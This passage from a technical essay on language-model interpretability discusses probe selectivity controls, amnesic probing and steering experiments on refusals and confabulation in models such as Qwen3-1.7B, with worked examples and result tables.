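In part-of-speech tagging, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Harding incorporates this result into her own framework, reasoning that a model's later layers presumably do not memorise, so a probe that can memorise is a poor stand-in for them.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to measuring selectivity with random tags because they create an unnatural task, in which a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb and the best strategy is to memorise the list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.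 The hidden states encode word identity, so even random tags can be partly decodable from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly one can describe the labels given the hidden states, which also accounts for how hard the labels are to extract.

A correctness dataset normally contains each question only once. If every question gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out questions, so the control AUROC will be about 0.5 for any probe. Selectivity, the probe's AUROC minus the control AUROC, then gives no more information than the probe's AUROC alone. The probe that reads only difficulty would have a selectivity of 0.35, yet the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property.

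A more useful control shuffles the correctness labels within groups. In the example with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, 450 easy questions and 100 hard ones would still be labeled "right", but they would be chosen at random. A control probe could learn only the two success rates. It would reach an AUROC of 0.85, the same as the probe on the real labels, so selectivity would be zero, which would expose the confound.

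*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a related kind of probe. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched, or copied, into another run of the model. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. States at the same position can still come from problems of different difficulty, and a further control would have to shuffle labels within each difficulty level to account for this.

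### Information that the task does not need

A probe can also find information that is really present in the hidden state but does not affect the behaviour under study. Language models learn to continue all kinds of text, so their hidden states contain much information that any one task does not need. A probe could probably recover a trivia question's language, length and style from the hidden state after the question, but the model might give the same answer if the state lacked those details.

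Researchers can test whether a probe detects properties the model doesn't need by making a property irrelevant to the task and seeing whether the probe still finds it. If it does, the probe's success doesn't show that the model needs the property. Most experiments on correctness probes resemble this test, because they ask the model only for an answer. The task doesn't reward estimating whether that answer will be right, yet a probe can still predict correctness.

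Kazei found a small example in Qwen3-1.7B using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature, associated with words such as "Sorry", was active on 97% of the model's refusals, so a classifier could use it to detect them. But the refusals did not open with apologies, and strengthening the feature produced no apologetic opening in 60 attempts.

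### Removing a property

The most direct test of use is to delete the information and see what changes, a method known as amnesic probing. The usual procedure trains a linear probe with a direction of unit length $w$, then subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

After the researcher removes the probe's direction from the hidden states, the probe gives every input the same score. A new probe may still succeed along another direction, so the researcher removes that one too, and repeats this until linear probes fail. If the model's behaviour changes, the removed information may have mattered. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions, which Harding describes as a way to judge how much any deletion would disturb the model.

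Harding notes that the procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards. Harding also notes that the procedure can remove too much, because directions for different properties usually overlap.

A small example shows how the overlap can mislead. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers: $k$, which reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact, and $d$, which reflects how easy the question is for anyone. The model decides whether to refuse from $d$ alone. Both numbers predict correctness, so a correctness probe learns the mixed direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. After removal, the second number becomes

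$$d' = d - 0.8\,(0.6k + 0.8d) = 0.36d - 0.48k$$

Refusals now depend only weakly on difficulty, and on $k$ with the wrong sign. The refusals get worse, as the use condition predicts, so a researcher could conclude that the model had been relying on self-knowledge, even though it had never used $k$.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because removing one direction may change nothing if the model holds the same information along others. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements, so deleting any one of them would have left the other four intact.

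Harding suggests an intervention to guard against overlap, which adjusts the hidden state in small steps to change one probe's output, with a penalty for changing the outputs of others. For correctness, those other probes would cover topic, difficulty, how well known the subject is and whether the model refuses. The method controls only for properties that researchers think to include.

Swapping hidden states between two inputs is an intervention that doesn't require training a probe, but the inputs should differ in only one property. It is feasible to find inputs that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, but much harder to find two questions that differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

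### Steering refusals on ConfabQA

Kazei ran the most relevant interventions on ConfabQA, the set of questions about events before and after the training cutoff. The interventions targeted refusal, which had been easier to predict from Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states than correctness. Kazei tested them on 30 questions that the model had refused, 30 that it had answered correctly and 30 post-cutoff questions on which it had confabulated, giving a confident wrong answer when it could have refused.

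Kazei took the direction from a probe trained to separate refusals from wrong answers, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, once, just before the model generated its first word. The table gives the size of this push as a multiple of the hidden state's average length, and negative values point away from refusal. A "refusal opening" is a first word such as "As", which normally begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". A judge model then classified each whole answer as a refusal or not.

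| Original outcome | Measure | −1.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Refusal opening | 0% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Judged a refusal | 10% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refused | Judged a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Judged correct | 93% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

The push reliably changed the first word but not the rest of the answer. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the model originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which was also wrong. Pushing in the other direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

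Kazei then repeated the test with two other directions. One was a feature from the sparse autoencoder that is active on every refusal. The other came from a numerical search for the vector that most increased the probability of a refusal opening. The three directions are 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each could turn nearly all the wrong answers into refusal openings. On 201 other wrong answers, they had these effects on the first word:

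| Direction | Push of 0.12 | Push of 0.30 | Push of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 92% |
| Autoencoder feature | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Numerical search | 54% | 100% | 100% |

All three directions produced full refusals on up to 30% of the original 30 wrong answers. Kazei also forced the first word of the model's answer without changing the hidden state. Forcing "As" produced refusals in 37% of cases, and forcing "No" produced them in 27%.

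Kazei considers the similar rates consistent with the first word carrying the whole effect, but notes that 30 questions per method are too few to show that the rates are equal. For Qwen, the design guarantees that the first word carries the effect. The push comes after the last of the model's 28 layers, so only the output layer receives the altered vector. To generate later words, the model uses values that its layers computed before the push. Two methods that produce the same first word must therefore produce the same answer, apart from rounding, so their agreement is not independent evidence about what makes the model refuse.

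### Why successful steering does not identify the model's own direction

The output layer explains how such different directions can have the same effect. Let $u$ be the difference between the output weights for "As" and those for the word that would otherwise come first, including the fixed scaling that the model applies beforehand. After a push of size $\alpha$ along $w$, "As" beats that word if

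$$u^\top(h + \alpha w) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \alpha > \frac{-u^\top h}{u^\top w}$$

provided that $u^\top w$ is positive. Any direction that points even slightly the same way as $u$ will eventually succeed. If $w$ lies exactly along $u$ and the required push is 3, a direction with a cosine of 0.25 to $u$ needs a push of 12. The two directions are about 76 degrees apart, but both work because of the part they share.

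The probe direction had a cosine of 0.25 with the autoencoder feature, which would imply that it needed about four times the push to have its full effect. It needed only about twice as much. Kazei's explanation is that the probe direction also makes other refusal openings, such as "There", more likely.

A direction that predicts behaviour well may be poor at changing it. Kazei's original probe was trained on hidden states after the model's final normalisation step. A second probe, trained on the states before that step, predicted refusals almost equally well (88.9% accuracy compared with 89.4%). Pushing along the second probe's direction changed the first word in 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the original at the same dose of about 0.9. Predictive accuracy depends on how refusals and wrong answers differ in the data, including differences that the output layer does not use.

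Steering shows that the probe direction has a specific effect on the first word, since equally large pushes in random directions produced refusal openings in at most 40% of cases. But a push can give the hidden state values that it never takes in normal operation, so this result does not establish whether ordinary variation along the direction determines when the model refuses.

Large pushes make this worse. In Llama 3.2 3B, pushes about eight times the hidden state's length turned 75% of wrong answers into judged refusals in one direction and 83% in the other. This looks like general disruption, and the test included only 12 wrong answers. The results for Gemma 2 2B are more convincing because the push was applied in a middle layer, so later layers could process it. A push shorter than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in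 random directions.

Even a complete account of refusal would not show that a model uses an estimate of its own correctness. All of Qwen's refusals on ConfabQA concerned events after the cutoff, so the model may be responding to the date in the question. Miao and Ungar's steering does not show this either, because it moves the direction for stated confidence rather than the one their accuracy probe found.

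### What failed probes and failed pushes leave open

A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information. A low loss proves that information is present, but a high loss makes the bound zero or negative, which does not constrain how much information there is. A probe can therefore fail because of its own limitations, even when the information is present.

A hidden state may encode correctness non-linearly. Suppose it holds two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal frequency, and the model's answer is right exactly when they have the same sign. Right answers have the states $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and wrong answers have $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Every linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5, although the product of the two numbers is $1$ for every right answer and $-1$ for every wrong one. Later layers are non-linear, so they could compute an equivalent of this product.

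The information may also be at another token. Kazei limits the weak correctness result for Qwen to the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, and proposes testing the token that holds the answer against the same text baselines. Orgad and colleagues found higher scores at the answer token.

Preprocessing can also hide a signal. After Kazei's compression to 16 numbers, no remaining direction had a cosine above 0.37 with the autoencoder feature that controlled refusal openings. The refusal probe still worked because refusals differ from wrong answers in other ways, but a weaker signal might have been lost. Varying the size from 4 to 64 numbers changed peak accuracy by at most about five points, so compression probably does not explain the correctness result.

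The search for a feature that marks confabulation also found none. The dictionary is a likely weakness of this search, because it came from the base version of Qwen and captured only about half the variation in the instruction-tuned version's hidden states.

Finally, Kazei shifted Qwen's hidden states along the correctness direction at layer 18. The largest shift turned 17% of wrong answers into right ones, and so did the largest shift in the opposite direction. Most of these changes came from the same five questions, which the model was already close to answering correctly. A better test of whether the model uses the direction is whether it refuses more often when the success signal is lowered. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 17%, with no relation to the size of the shift.

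This is some, but not strong, evidence against use in this model. The correctness probe had barely beaten the text baselines, so its direction may have carried little self-knowledge for the model to use. The test also covered only one direction at one layer and one token, and the model might hold the same information elsewhere. Kazei notes that the result conflicts with earlier reports that steering can make models more truthful. Those earlier experiments changed several parts of the model at once and used questions about common misconceptions, and nobody has yet reconciled the conflicting findings.
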